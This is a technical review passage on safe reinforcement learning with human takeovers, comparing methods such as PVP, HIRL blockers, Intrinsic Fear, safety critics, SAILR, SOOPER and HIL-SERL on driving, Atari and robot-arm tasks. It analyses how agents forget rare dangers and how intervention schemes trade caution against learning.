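This bound averages over all the states the car visits, so it gives little protection in a rare emergency. In the original braking example, a supervisor who misses every obstacle fails to step in on at most eight steps in a million. If that supervisor never acts badly and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is at most 0.0008, which looks excellent even though the car hits every obstacle.

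People who take over also don't always act better than the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely supervise a simulated robot arm in three tasks, then judged each correction with a value function from a fully trained policy. Depending on the participant and task, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and in 30% of takeovers the arm ended up further from its goal. PVP would have labelled all of these human actions +1 and all of the robot's −1. However, the value function measured progress towards the goal, and human corrections may do better when judged on safety, such as when a driver slams on the brakes.

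Supervisors can also be too careful. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, and Li and colleagues found that their trained cars drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who stays behind a slow vehicle when overtaking would be better. Its method starts with a version of PVP that learns a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. It then trains a second policy on a reward and switches between the two policies based on the program's confidence in each. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) instead describes a version of PVP that adds an imitation loss to keep the policy closer to the person's behaviour.

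Users found PVP pleasant to work with. Five students with driving licences rated four methods from 1 to 5, in random order.

| Rating (higher is better) | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does what I intend | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Agent learns fast and performs well | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Freedom from stress | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

The questionnaire told participants to give a low performance score to an agent that forgot what they had taught it. Part of PVP's advantage comes from its steady driving. PVP adds no random variation to the agent's actions, because jittery steering is tiring to watch and hard to correct.

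Constant attention remains the most demanding of the three conditions. AIM, the method in the 2025 study by Cai and colleagues, relaxes it by reversing the signs of the proxy value. The person's action gets −1 and an agent action that clearly differs from it gets +1, so a high value predicts that a person would want to intervene. After one or two fully supervised episodes, the agent asks for help whenever the value exceeds a threshold. The program sets this threshold so that about 5% of the agent's own past states would trigger a request.

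With 2,000 steps of an expert's time, AIM reached 82% success in MetaDrive, compared with 62% for PVP. AIM used the time more efficiently because the expert did not have to watch the rest of the 7,700 steps. Using the same +1 and −1 as rewards instead of values lowered success to 61%. In all these tests, the expert was a program that responds instantly. A person who has stopped watching could hardly understand the situation in the 0.8 seconds that the braking car allows.

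In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the same three researchers try to give the supervisor more warning by displaying where the car will be over the next second if it keeps repeating its current action. The supervisor can then step in before the danger is close. But when the correction comes early, the car never enters the dangerous states, so it collects no examples of what to do there.

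The method, PPL, fills this gap with predicted states. When a person takes over, PPL assumes the person would prefer the same correction in each of the next few states on the predicted path. It trains the policy directly, without a value function, by raising the probability of the person's action relative to the agent's in these predicted states. It also trains the policy to imitate the person's actions in the real states.

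With a real person and 10,000 steps in MetaDrive, PPL reached 76% success, compared with 46% for PVP and 11% for HACO. It needed 2,900 human steps, while PVP needed 4,900. PVP had earlier reached 86%, but with four times as many total steps, so PPL's advantage is mainly speed.

PPL worked best when it applied each correction to four predicted states, or 0.4 seconds of driving. With more states, success eventually fell, because the correction was no longer right for the later ones. The assumption that a correction stays right holds well for an emergency stop, where hard braking is correct until the car is at rest, but poorly for a skid, where the driver has to straighten the wheel again as the tyres regain their grip.

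## How can an agent keep avoiding dangers it no longer meets?

An agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops collecting data about it. Training continues on everything else, and each update to a neural network can also shift its estimates for situations missing from the data. If the estimate for a dangerous action rises far enough, the agent tries the action again, causes harm and has to learn to avoid it again.

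The braking car cannot avoid meeting obstacles, so it keeps getting new examples of them. But they are so rare that even a replay buffer of a million transitions contains none about 37% of the time.

### Repeating an old mistake

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) traces the forgetting of dangers to neural networks. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for each state does not forget, because updating one entry doesn't change the others. In a network, storing more past experience only slows the forgetting. Suppose an agent crashes 1,000 times in its first million steps and never in the next 99 million. Even if it stores every step and samples them uniformly for training, the share of crashes in the samples falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

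Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player on a hillside moves left or right, with some random slippage, and earns more reward the higher it stands. If it climbs too far, it falls off the edge and the episode ends. The solution is to climb close to the edge and then step back. Deep Q-learning soon found a good policy, but with further training the policy degraded to always moving right. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which rises all the way to the edge.

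In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues found the same pattern in Pong. They made the bottom of the screen off limits and penalised the agent for moving its paddle there. The penalty was larger than any reward the agent could get in a game. The agent learned to stay away most of the time, but its violation rate levelled off above zero.

To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had mastered the game while a program blocked every violation, and counted how often it still attempted one. They repeated the count with learning switched off, and with the agent always choosing its most probable action instead of sampling from its policy.

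| Attempted violations per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice according to the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action only | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices did not reduce the violations while learning was on, but switching off learning did, so random choices were not the cause. Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the policy assigned to a catastrophic action. Long after the agent had mastered Pong, this probability kept swinging between $10^{-9}$, which is suitably low, and 0.3, at which the agent soon attempts the action again.

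Freezing a policy therefore stops it from forgetting, but also from learning anything new. The timing of the freeze matters too, because a policy frozen when the probability was 0.3 would have kept the fault permanently.

### A person who blocks and a program that takes over

The program that blocked the violations came from a method called HIRL, human intervention reinforcement learning. Its steps are:

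1. The agent proposes an action, and a person checks it before it takes effect.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its normal reward.
3. The computer stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it.
4. After a few hours, a neural network called the blocker learns to predict these labels.
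5. The blocker replaces the person and stays in place for the rest of training.

The blocker scores each proposed action and blocks those that score above a threshold. The designers set the threshold low to miss fewer dangerous actions, even though this blocks more harmless ones.

Blocking also removes the problem of delayed credit. When a supervisor blocks a wrong choice by the braking car and brakes hard instead, the car ends up in the same state as if it had chosen to brake hard itself. The two choices differ only in the immediate penalty, so the agent can learn each of the eight decisions separately instead of having to get all eight right by chance.

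Saunders and colleagues tried the method on three Atari games, which they slowed down so that a person could keep up for a little over four hours. In Pong the catastrophe was entering the forbidden zone, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defences, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. They chose catastrophes that the right action could prevent at the last moment, so the supervisor did not need to be good at the game. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

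With HIRL, there were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked for agents with other designs, even one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner has more varied ways to die, and the blocker missed some, but deaths still fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

The Pong blocker needed 120 examples of blocked actions. The agent attempted a violation about once in 166 observations, and the supervisor took 0.8 seconds per observation, so the work came to

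$$0.8\ \text{s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a violation only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year before the agent had encountered every ledge it could fall from.

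The braking car would be just as demanding. An untrained agent proposes a wrong action at 80% of the eight decisions for each obstacle, or 6.4 times on average. Collecting 120 blocked actions would therefore take about 19 obstacles. Because an obstacle appears only once in about a million decisions, and each decision takes 0.8 seconds, this would take about 170 days. If the engineers staged an obstacle in every episode, it would take about four hours, although 19 obstacles is a small sample of what can appear on a road.

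### Intrinsic Fear

Lipton and colleagues use a classifier as well, but theirs discourages dangerous choices instead of blocking them, and it needs no supervisor. The agent only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. Their method, Intrinsic Fear, adds these steps to deep Q-learning:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, put the last $k$ states before it into a danger buffer. The number $k$ is the fear radius.
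2. Put states further from any catastrophe into a safe buffer.
3. After every move, train a classifier $F(s)$ on a batch drawn half from each buffer, the same equal split that RLPD uses for demonstrations. $F(s)$ estimates the probability that a catastrophe is close.
4. Subtract the classifier's output, multiplied by a fear factor $\lambda$, from the Q-learning target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

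(The published target omits $\gamma$.) The fear factor starts at zero and rises gradually to its full value. The danger buffer keeps its contents permanently, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Half of the classifier's training data therefore still comes from just before a catastrophe, however long the agent has avoided one.

The penalty could make the agent avoid states that a good policy needs to pass through. Lipton and colleagues bound this loss. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the average reward per step, with rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose the best policy $\pi^*$ is in the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$. If $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy under the penalised reward, then

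$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\tilde\pi) \le \lambda\epsilon$$

The penalty lowers the score of $\pi^*$ by at most $\lambda\epsilon$ per step. Under the penalised reward, $\tilde\pi$ scores at least as high as $\pi^*$, and removing the penalty can only raise its score. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\tilde\pi$ therefore loses at most 0.005 per step relative to $\pi^*$. With $\lambda = 40$, the value in the Adventure Seeker experiment, the same $\epsilon$ allows a loss of up to 0.4, which is a weak assurance. A second theorem covers an imperfect classifier, whose errors do less damage as its training data grow.

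In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with Intrinsic Fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, a short radius worked only in some runs. In the others, the classifier flagged danger five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20. They also tried sampling catastrophic states more often for the ordinary updates, but this was no better than standard deep Q-learning.

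In three Atari games, agents with Intrinsic Fear earned more reward than standard deep Q-learning agents. In Asteroids they also lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest they lost lives at about the same rate as the standard agents, so the higher score there is no evidence of safer play. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the standard agent never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with Intrinsic Fear learned to cross.

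For the braking car, the method would help the agent keep braking more than it would help it learn to brake. The classifier takes only states as input. If an untrained agent brakes hard once, then makes a mistake and crashes, the state after its correct choice also goes into the danger buffer. Until some stops succeed, there is little data to train the classifier to rate that state as safer than the one after a wrong choice.

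### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based reward shaping also gives an early warning, but without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step. Over an episode, these additions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

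The last step holds if the final state has a potential of zero. The total then depends only on where the episode starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

If the potential is $-\lambda F(s)$ and we ignore discounting, a car loses $\lambda$ points when it enters a danger zone and gets them back when it leaves, even if it leaves by crashing. Intrinsic Fear subtracts points at every step in the zone and never returns them. Potential-based shaping can therefore speed up learning, but the lasting deterrent has to come from the ordinary crash penalty.

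UNREAL, an agent DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, gives the network a second task without changing the reward. From a few recent frames, the network predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. The training program samples examples for this task so that half precede a non-zero reward. The policy and value function share some of the network's layers with this task, so those layers have to keep representing cues that a reward or penalty is coming, but the prediction does not itself make the agent avoid anything.

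### Safety critics

A classifier with a fixed radius treats the sixth state before a crash as safe and the fifth as dangerous. A safety critic avoids such a cut-off by using TD learning to carry the danger backwards. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, define harm as entering a state from which the agent cannot return. If $c(s)$ is 1 in such a state and 0 elsewhere, the discounted probability of harm satisfies

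$$Q_{\text{harm}}(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{harm}}(s',a')\big]$$

where the policy under examination chooses $a'$. The size of the crash penalty and the rewards for driving do not enter into it. HACO's intervention cost has a similar form, though it predicts conflicts with a supervisor instead of harm.

If a car is certain to crash, the value is 1 at the crash, $\gamma$ one step before it and $\gamma^2$ two steps before. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 0.92 eight steps before the crash and 0.62 at 48 steps. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it is only 0.09 at 48 steps. A low value can therefore mean either that harm is unlikely or that it is far off.

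Now suppose an obstacle appears and the half-trained car brakes hard with probability 0.9 at each decision. Any other choice leads to a crash at the next step. If $h_k$ is the value when the car still needs $k$ hard brakes, then $h_0 = 0$ and

$$h_k = 0.99\,\big(0.1 + 0.9\,h_{k-1}\big)$$

| Hard brakes still needed | Discounted probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.34 |
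| 8 | 0.55 |

At the first decision, hard braking has a value of $0.99\,h_7$, or 0.50, and any other action has a value of 0.99, so the critic's values clearly distinguish the right action from the wrong ones.

It does so because this car is already fairly good at braking. For an untrained car, the two values are almost equal, as are its ordinary $Q$ values. If a reliable emergency program takes over after the first decision, the two values are 0 and 0.99. A safety critic is therefore most informative when it assumes a competent policy will act next.

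### Handing over control

Thananjeyan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, describes a method called Recovery RL, which trains two policies. One pursues the task, and the other gets the robot out of danger. The safety critic decides between them:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{task policy's choice } a & \text{if } Q_{\text{harm}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ \text{recovery policy's choice} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

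With a threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.3, the half-trained car would hand over control at the first decision even if it proposed to brake hard, because braking hard has a value of 0.50. The task policy would regain control once it proposed an action with a value below the threshold.

Keeping the two policies separate also partly protects against forgetting. Thousands of hours of training on empty roads can change the task policy without affecting a recovery policy that has its own network and trains on emergencies.

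SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, compares the proposed action with what a backup policy $\mu$ would do. The critic here estimates the harm that follows if the backup policy acts from the next step on. SAILR intervenes when

$$Q_{\text{harm}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{harm}}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small tolerance, unrelated to the average reward above, and $Q_{\text{harm}}(s,\mu)$ is the value of the backup policy's own choice. If the backup always brakes hard for an obstacle, holding speed has a difference of 0.99, so SAILR overrides it, and it leaves hard braking alone.

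The comparison matters most where no action is safe. Suppose the car has entered an icy bend too fast, and even the backup policy would crash 30% of the time. With a fixed threshold of 0.1, the recovery policy would override every action the agent chose, even if its own were no safer. SAILR overrides only actions that are riskier than the backup's, so the agent can still try other ways round the bend.

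After an intervention, the backup policy controls the real system, but the learning algorithm receives a different record. In that record, the run ended at the rejected action with a reward of −1. Any standard algorithm can learn from such data, and it learns to avoid actions that trigger an intervention. Wagener and colleagues prove that this makes the policy safe even after the designers remove the backup. If the critic is exact and training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on the altered task, then

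$$\text{harm}(\hat\pi) \le \text{harm}(\mu) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the final policy and harm is the discounted probability of harm from the start. The tolerance has to be very small, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ an $\eta$ of 0.001 already adds 0.1. Training also has to be very good. If each step earns up to 1 point, returns can reach 100, and a policy that falls short by a single point has an $\varepsilon$ of 1, which makes the guarantee empty.

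SAILR can also override good actions, which lowers the return by at most $2P/(1-\gamma)$, where $P$ is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. If $P$ is 1%, the loss is at most 2% of the maximum possible return. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard methods with safety constraints, and its final policies performed well without the backup.

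### The worst margin instead of the sum

A safety critic still learns from a signal that is zero until harm occurs. Reachability methods replace it with a margin $g(s)$, which is positive in a safe state and negative after a failure. For the car, this could be the distance to the obstacle in metres, with −5 for a crash. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build on a backup rule from 2019 that carries the smallest future margin back to the present:

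$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1 in a predictable environment, $V(s)$ becomes the worst margin the agent will experience if it acts as safely as possible.

Suppose a car passes through distances of 30, 20 and 10 metres and stops 2 metres short of the obstacle. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values from the stop back to 30 metres are 2, 2.08, 2.26 and 2.54. If the car crashes instead, they are −5, −4.85, −4.60 and −4.26. The value at 30 metres is already positive if the car will stop in time and negative if it will crash.

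Scoring a run by its smallest safety margin suits rare harm because the safe steps cannot outweigh the dangerous one. If 999 steps are worth 1 point each and one is worth −5, their sum is 994 but their minimum is −5. The margin also varies when nothing goes wrong, so a car that stops with 20 centimetres to spare learns from the near miss. A critic trained only on crashes would record the same run as entirely safe.

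However, the minimum runs over time, and the formula still averages over chance. If an empty road has a margin of 100 metres and an obstacle that the car will hit appears with a probability of 0.001, the expected next value is

$$0.999 \times 100 + 0.001 \times (-5) \approx 99.9$$

so the danger almost disappears before the obstacle is in view. Rao and colleagues take the worst case over disturbances instead, as if an opponent chose them. If placing the obstacle counts as one of the opponent's moves, a car that would fail to brake gets a value near −5 however rarely obstacles appear. A car that would stop gets about 2, so it has no need to crawl along empty roads.

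### One value for safety and the task

When a separate safety program overrides a task policy, the two can work against each other. Rao and colleagues point out that a task policy with no regard for safety keeps pushing against the limit, and the safety program keeps pulling it back with jerky corrections. Their method puts a ceiling on the value of the task. Leaving out the disturbances, the joint value is

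$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,g\} + \gamma\min\Big\{r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\Big\}$$

Here $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the reachability value of the agent's current policy. If holding speed is expected to earn 50 points but leads to a crash with a safety value of −5, the joint value is close to −5, and a larger task reward would not raise it.

The ceiling should have no effect in safe states, so the designer multiplies the margin by a large number $K$. If rewards are at most 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the least cautious safe policy keeps a margin of 0.1, the theory requires a $K$ of at least 1,010. Rao and colleagues prove that, under this and some further conditions, the method finds the highest return any safe policy can achieve. The safety value must be learned faster than the joint value to keep up with the changing policy.

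The proof covers agents that store a separate value for every state and action. For larger tasks, the researchers used neural networks. They tested these on 11 simulated control tasks, most of which involved making a robot walk or run, while an opponent disturbed the robot. The table shows the average reward in three of these tasks, with the average safety cost per episode in brackets.

| Task | Joint value | Separate safety filter | PPO with an adjustable penalty |
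|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) |
| Two-legged walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) |
| Walker with a speed limit | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) |

The joint value's cost stayed at or below 0.03 in all 11 tasks, and it earned more reward than the safety filter in ten. The results show that an agent can be safe without losing much performance. They provide little evidence about forgetting, because a walking robot is always at risk of falling and so constantly practises staying upright.

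### Separate emergency and regular controllers

In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) assign the two aims to separate controllers but train them together. A regular controller and an emergency controller both act at every step. The emergency controller maximises the chance of staying safe over a very long run, and it assumes that the regular controller will make the worst possible choice.

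The emergency controller is trained to raise $\Lambda$, where the chance of remaining safe for $n$ steps shrinks roughly as $\Lambda^n$. With a $\Lambda$ of 0.999, the system stays safe for 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. Permanent safety requires a $\Lambda$ of 1. The emergency controller learns on a faster timescale than the regular controller, which then minimises its average cost as if the system will stay in the safe region.

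Lin and colleagues tested the method in a grid of 25 cells and in a simplified driving task with 169 safe states, with 100 training runs for each. The final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero and usually reached the goal, while two earlier methods had high violation probabilities in the same tasks. But the designers had built in an action called Shield that prevents any move into a hazard, so the emergency controller only had to learn when to use it. That is much easier than learning to time eight hard brakes. The guarantee also excludes training, when both controllers sometimes acted at random.

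### Exploring from a cautious policy

In *SOOPER*, the method of Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the agent starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. It then explores beyond it and returns to it in time. The steps are:

1. Train several neural networks to predict what each action will lead to. Where they disagree, data are scarce.
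2. Estimate the future safety cost if the cautious policy took over after the proposed action, and add a surcharge wherever the networks disagree.
3. Add the cost already incurred in this episode. If the total reaches a fixed budget, let the cautious policy act.
4. Improve the agent's own policy inside the learned model, with a bonus for visiting uncertain states.

For example, suppose the budget is 0.10 and the agent has used 0.02. If the predicted further cost is 0.05 and the surcharge is 0.04, the total is 0.11, so the cautious policy takes over. After more data from similar states, the surcharge might fall to 0.01, and the agent could take the same action.

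In step 4, a simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the handover only if it can do better by itself. Wendl and colleagues prove that the method stays within its budget with high probability throughout training if the cautious policy is safe to begin with and the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

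In five simulated tasks, the cautious policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong physics. SOOPER stayed within its limits in all five and performed at least as well as every other method that stayed within them. The researchers then trained a small remote-controlled race car, which chose an action 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car earned roughly twice the reward of its initial policy and met the safety constraint throughout. This is good evidence that such a method can work outside a simulator. However, the constraint limits the average cost, so it doesn't rule out a severe accident in a single run.

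### Where the protection can fail

Each of these methods needs some knowledge of harm, and an agent that learns it from scratch has to cause harm first. The simplest remedy is to collect failures elsewhere. Recovery RL trains its safety critic on recorded data before the robot starts to learn, and Thananjeyan's thesis also transfers recovery behaviour from other tasks. Designers can also stage crashes in a simulator. A human who blocks dangerous choices provides examples of them without the damage, and a margin lets the agent learn from near misses.

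These sources cover only the dangers that somebody recorded, staged or recognised. A critic can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, and a learning agent is likely to visit them. The Road Runner blocker had this problem because its training examples came from the early play of an agent that later behaved differently. SOOPER addresses this problem directly by adding a penalty where data is lacking. The penalty depends on how much its networks disagree, so it works only if they disagree where they are wrong. If they all make the same mistake about ice, the penalty will be small on an icy road.

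Another approach is to make policy updates pessimistic. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) first nudges the policy in the direction that makes it perform worse, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original policy. The paper shows that, in a simplified case, this gives more weight to unlikely actions that are unsafe. This can help against forgetting, because an ordinary policy gradient gives less weight to an action as it becomes less likely. But in the same analysis, the method gives less weight to unlikely actions that are safe, which would include hard braking for a car that hardly ever does it.

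Pessimism, like a heavy crash penalty, can also make an agent too cautious. A low threshold or a large added penalty may keep it away from every situation it could learn from. SAILR limits this by requiring only that an action be no worse than the backup's, and SOOPER by rewarding visits to uncertain states within the budget, but neither removes the trade-off between caution and learning. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR performs well only if interventions stop during training, and that its theory gives no conditions under which they will.

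Finally, an agent that always has protection may come to depend on it. The Pong agent still attempted a violation about once in 80 games after it had mastered the game, so it would have started causing catastrophes again without the blocker. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the blocker should never be switched off. SAILR's theorem covers the agent without its backup, but only for the policy it has when training stops. If the agent kept learning without the backup, it could forget like the others.

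Permanent protection is also vulnerable to forgetting. If a safety critic keeps training on recent data, that data will contain fewer and fewer dangerous states, so the critic needs a store of old failures like the danger buffer in Intrinsic Fear. A frozen critic or recovery policy does not forget, but it cannot adapt to new roads or worn brakes. Good results with the protection on also do not show what the agent can do without it. SOOPER's safety results, for instance, are for the learned policy together with its cautious fallback. To find out whether the braking car can still stop on its own, engineers would have to switch off the protection in a simulator and stage the obstacles again.

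## How well do human takeovers work on real robots, and what do they cost?

Real robots have learned precise skills in minutes or hours with help from human takeovers, and some then succeeded in every test. Most of these robots assemble or move objects, so a failure usually means a dropped part rather than an injury. Only a few studies include anything like an emergency.

### HIL-SERL

Many recent systems build on HIL-SERL, the subject of *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). A robot arm learns from camera images in five steps:

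1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, and earns a reward only when the classifier recognises success.
4. The operator takes over when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state from which it could not recover. The program stores the human steps in both the demonstration buffer and the robot's own buffer.
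5. RLPD, which draws half of each batch from either buffer, updates the policy. The operator takes over less and less as the robot improves.

The table shows five of the tasks. The imitation policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
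| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Mount a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL also reached 100% on the other individual tasks, including assembling parts of a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Its robots took 5.4 seconds per attempt on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation. Discounting makes faster success worth more in reinforcement learning, while an imitation policy is trained to match even slow demonstrations.

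Takeovers mattered most in tasks that require continuous adjustment. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with extra demonstrations, for a total of 200, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% on pan flipping. In another task, the robot used a whip to knock a block out of a tower. A person can't usefully correct a whip mid-swing, so the robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

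Luo and colleagues also looked for critical states, which they define by the variance of $Q$ when they add small random changes to the action. While the robot learned to insert the memory card, this variance grew along its most-visited route, a narrow path to the slot. The measure shows where precision matters for success, but it would be poor at detecting rare dangers, because a critic can hardly learn how $Q$ differs between similar actions in states the robot seldom visits.

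### A robot that stops for people

Peng and colleagues used PVP4Real, the version of Proxy Value Propagation with an added imitation loss, to train a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot without rewards or pretraining. The robots chose an action every 0.2 seconds for 2,000 steps, so a person supervised each for about seven minutes. Including computing time, training took less than 15 minutes.

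The delivery robot had to drive along a corridor past obstacles and people. In one test, a person suddenly appeared in front of it and left after two seconds. The robot passed if it stopped immediately and then drove on. Peng and colleagues ran 20 trials of each test and compared the robot with one that learned by behaviour cloning from about 2,000 steps of human driving.

| Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
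|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

A gap as large as the one in emergency stops would arise by chance in only about 3 of 1,000 such comparisons. Requiring the robot to drive on also matters, because a robot that never moved would otherwise pass. The cloned policy sometimes stopped unnecessarily.

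In a second task, the robots followed a person who might stop without warning, and failed if they came within one metre. The delivery robot passed 85% of these sudden-stop trials, compared with 45% for behaviour cloning, and the four-legged robot passed 100%, compared with 80%. These trials directly test a critical behaviour, but not a rare one, because people also crossed the robot's path and stopped suddenly during training. Seven minutes was therefore long enough for the supervisor to show the right response.

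### Programs that do most of the intervening

Operators spend much of their time rescuing attempts that are harmless but going nowhere. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, hand this work to a program. A network estimates the robot's progress $V_t$, from 0 at the start to 1 at success, and the program compares recent progress with an expected rate $\varepsilon$:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(\varepsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\big), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.005$$

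Here $\Delta V$ is the change in progress over one step. A second network predicts $R_t$, and the program intervenes when the prediction reaches zero. If progress rises by 0.01 per step, every term is negative and the robot continues. If progress stays flat for eight steps, every term is positive and the program intervenes. It then searches a memory of earlier recoveries for a similar situation, and a recovery policy steers the robot towards the better state that followed that situation.

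Across five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but that is only seven more successes in 100 test episodes, 20 per task, and could be due to chance. The progress network and the memory came from earlier recorded attempts, and the 14.6% does not include any human effort spent on those attempts.

This trigger works better for a stuck robot than for a car in danger. A car that drives towards an obstacle without slowing keeps getting closer to its destination, so its estimated progress may keep rising until it crashes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that people are still needed for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

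Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), changes how control is divided as the robot learns. A scheduler chooses between the learned policy, a controller that returns the arm to a recorded successful path, and a programmed routine that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler learns the value of each option, with a small penalty for assistance. It also regularly runs the learned policy without help to measure its current ability. In one task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

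Over five tasks, people controlled 0.77% of the steps and average success was 89.7%, compared with 54% and 83.7% under HIL-SERL. But automated and human help together still accounted for 56% of the steps. The programmed routine was also essential, since success was zero in two tasks when neither it nor human corrections were used. Part of the reduction in operators' time therefore depends on engineers writing a suitable routine for each task.

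### Changing how corrections shape the critic

When a human rescues the robot, the rescue can raise the estimated value of the mistakes that came before it, and HIL-SERL does not correct for this. Its developers warn operators against long takeovers that finish the task, especially early in training.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how HIL-SERL's critic valued faulty steps in successful runs that included takeovers. In all five tasks, the critic assigned those steps a higher value than the return that followed them, even though that return included the human rescue.

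Their method, PACT, first locates the faulty stretch. A network trained on demonstrations estimates progress, and PACT marks the steps from $t_a$, where estimated progress begins to fall, to $t_r$, where it recovers or the person takes over. It then lowers the TD target $y_t$ for those steps:

$$y_t^{\text{new}} = y_t - e^{-3(t_r-t)/(t_r-t_a)}\,\max\{Q(s_h,a_n) - Q(s_h,a_h),\,0\}$$

where $s_h$ is the state at the takeover, $a_n$ the agent's action there and $a_h$ the person's. If the critic values the agent's action at 0.6 and the person's at 0.4, the target falls by 0.2 at the last marked step and by 0.01 at the first. A separate loss moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

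Average success rose from 58% to 82.5%, and human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3% of steps. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, success rose from 10% to 62.5%. However, the formula has a weakness similar to that of HACO's intervention cost. The correction is zero once the critic rates the person's action above the agent's, and the formula then does nothing to discourage the agent from approaching the danger.

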